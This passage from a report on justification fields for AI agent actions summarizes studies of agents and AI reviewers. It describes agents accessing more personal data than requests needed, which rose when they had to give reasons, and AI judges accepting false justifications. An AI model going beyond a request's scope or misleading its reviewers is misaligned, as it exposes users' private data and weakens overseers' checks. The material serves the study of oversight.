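| Stock phrases on routine actions | Ask less often | In hospitals, for responses to alerts but not for the quality of reasons |
| Entries match their actions but add no information | Change the question | With agents, for one kind of question |
| Specific entries are often false, or promises lapse | Have software check them | On constructed scenarios, without human reviewers |
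| Good entries that nobody acts on | Send them to someone who replies | In hospitals only |
| No added information, even after other repairs | Remove the field | Not directly |

The best evidence on changing the question comes from *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that look up more personal data than a request requires. For example, an agent asked only for a bank balance might also fetch the transaction history. The researchers had four models plan their tool calls for moderately specific and vague requests under four conditions.

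| What the agent had to do | Unneeded categories of personal data accessed per request | Needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.26 | 94% |
| Justify each planned call | 2.46 | 96% |
| Remove unjustified calls | 1.43 | 91% |
| Justify each call, then remove unjustified ones | 1.29 | 89% |

On its own, requiring reasons made the agents access 9% more unneeded data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models treated a stated reason as permission. The instruction to remove calls cut the excess by 36%, and doing both cut it by 43%, though the agents then also left out more tools they needed. The benchmark strictly counts anything beyond the user's literal words as excess, but human raters agreed that 71% of a sample of the extra calls were unwanted. For the branch cleanup, this suggests replacing "Why is this deletion needed?" with "Which of these branches has the user not clearly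 asked you to delete? Leave them out." Nobody seems to have tested that version on destructive commands.

Automatic checks are the natural fix for false tickets and broken promises, and typed claims make such checks possible. Zhu and Wang advise that a review screen built on typed claims should show only information relevant to the decision. A nicer display does not replace checking the facts, since the redesigned screen that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate.

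If an AI reviewer accepts false justifications, its instructions may be easier to change than the field. Cai and colleagues found that telling ten AI judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, compared with showing them the same persuasive explanations without that instruction. Telling the judges to answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. The effects ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of one point for another, so each team would need to test these instructions on its own reviewer.

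Making entries visible to someone who replies worked for doctors. They changed their prescribing when colleagues could read their reasons, and their comments led to repairs when a team read them every day. An agent won't remember a reply in its next session, so its entries have to go to whoever maintains its instructions or saved notes. If that person read 20 entries a week and used them to rewrite the instructions, it might help more than commenting on each entry, but this is untested.

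Removing the field is the right repair when its entries add no more information than shuffled ones, rewording the question hasn't helped, and reviewers catch as many bad requests without the justifications as with them. Hospitals do retire prompts. Doctors at the two in Riyadh overrode the alert about changing from injections to tablets 97.8% of the time, and the hospitals switched it off within a year, for reasons unrelated to the research.

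A team can test removing the field by randomly assigning sessions to three groups. In the first, the agent writes justifications and reviewers see them. In the second, the agent writes them but reviewers don't see them. In the third, the agent doesn't write any. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the text helps reviewers. Comparing the last two shows whether having to write a reason changes what the agent does, for better or, as in the personal data experiment, for worse. If the requirement improves the agent's behavior but the text doesn't help reviewers, the team should keep the requirement and hide the text from reviewers. If neither improves, the field can only be useful as a record, so before deleting it the team should ask its investigators when they last used an entry.
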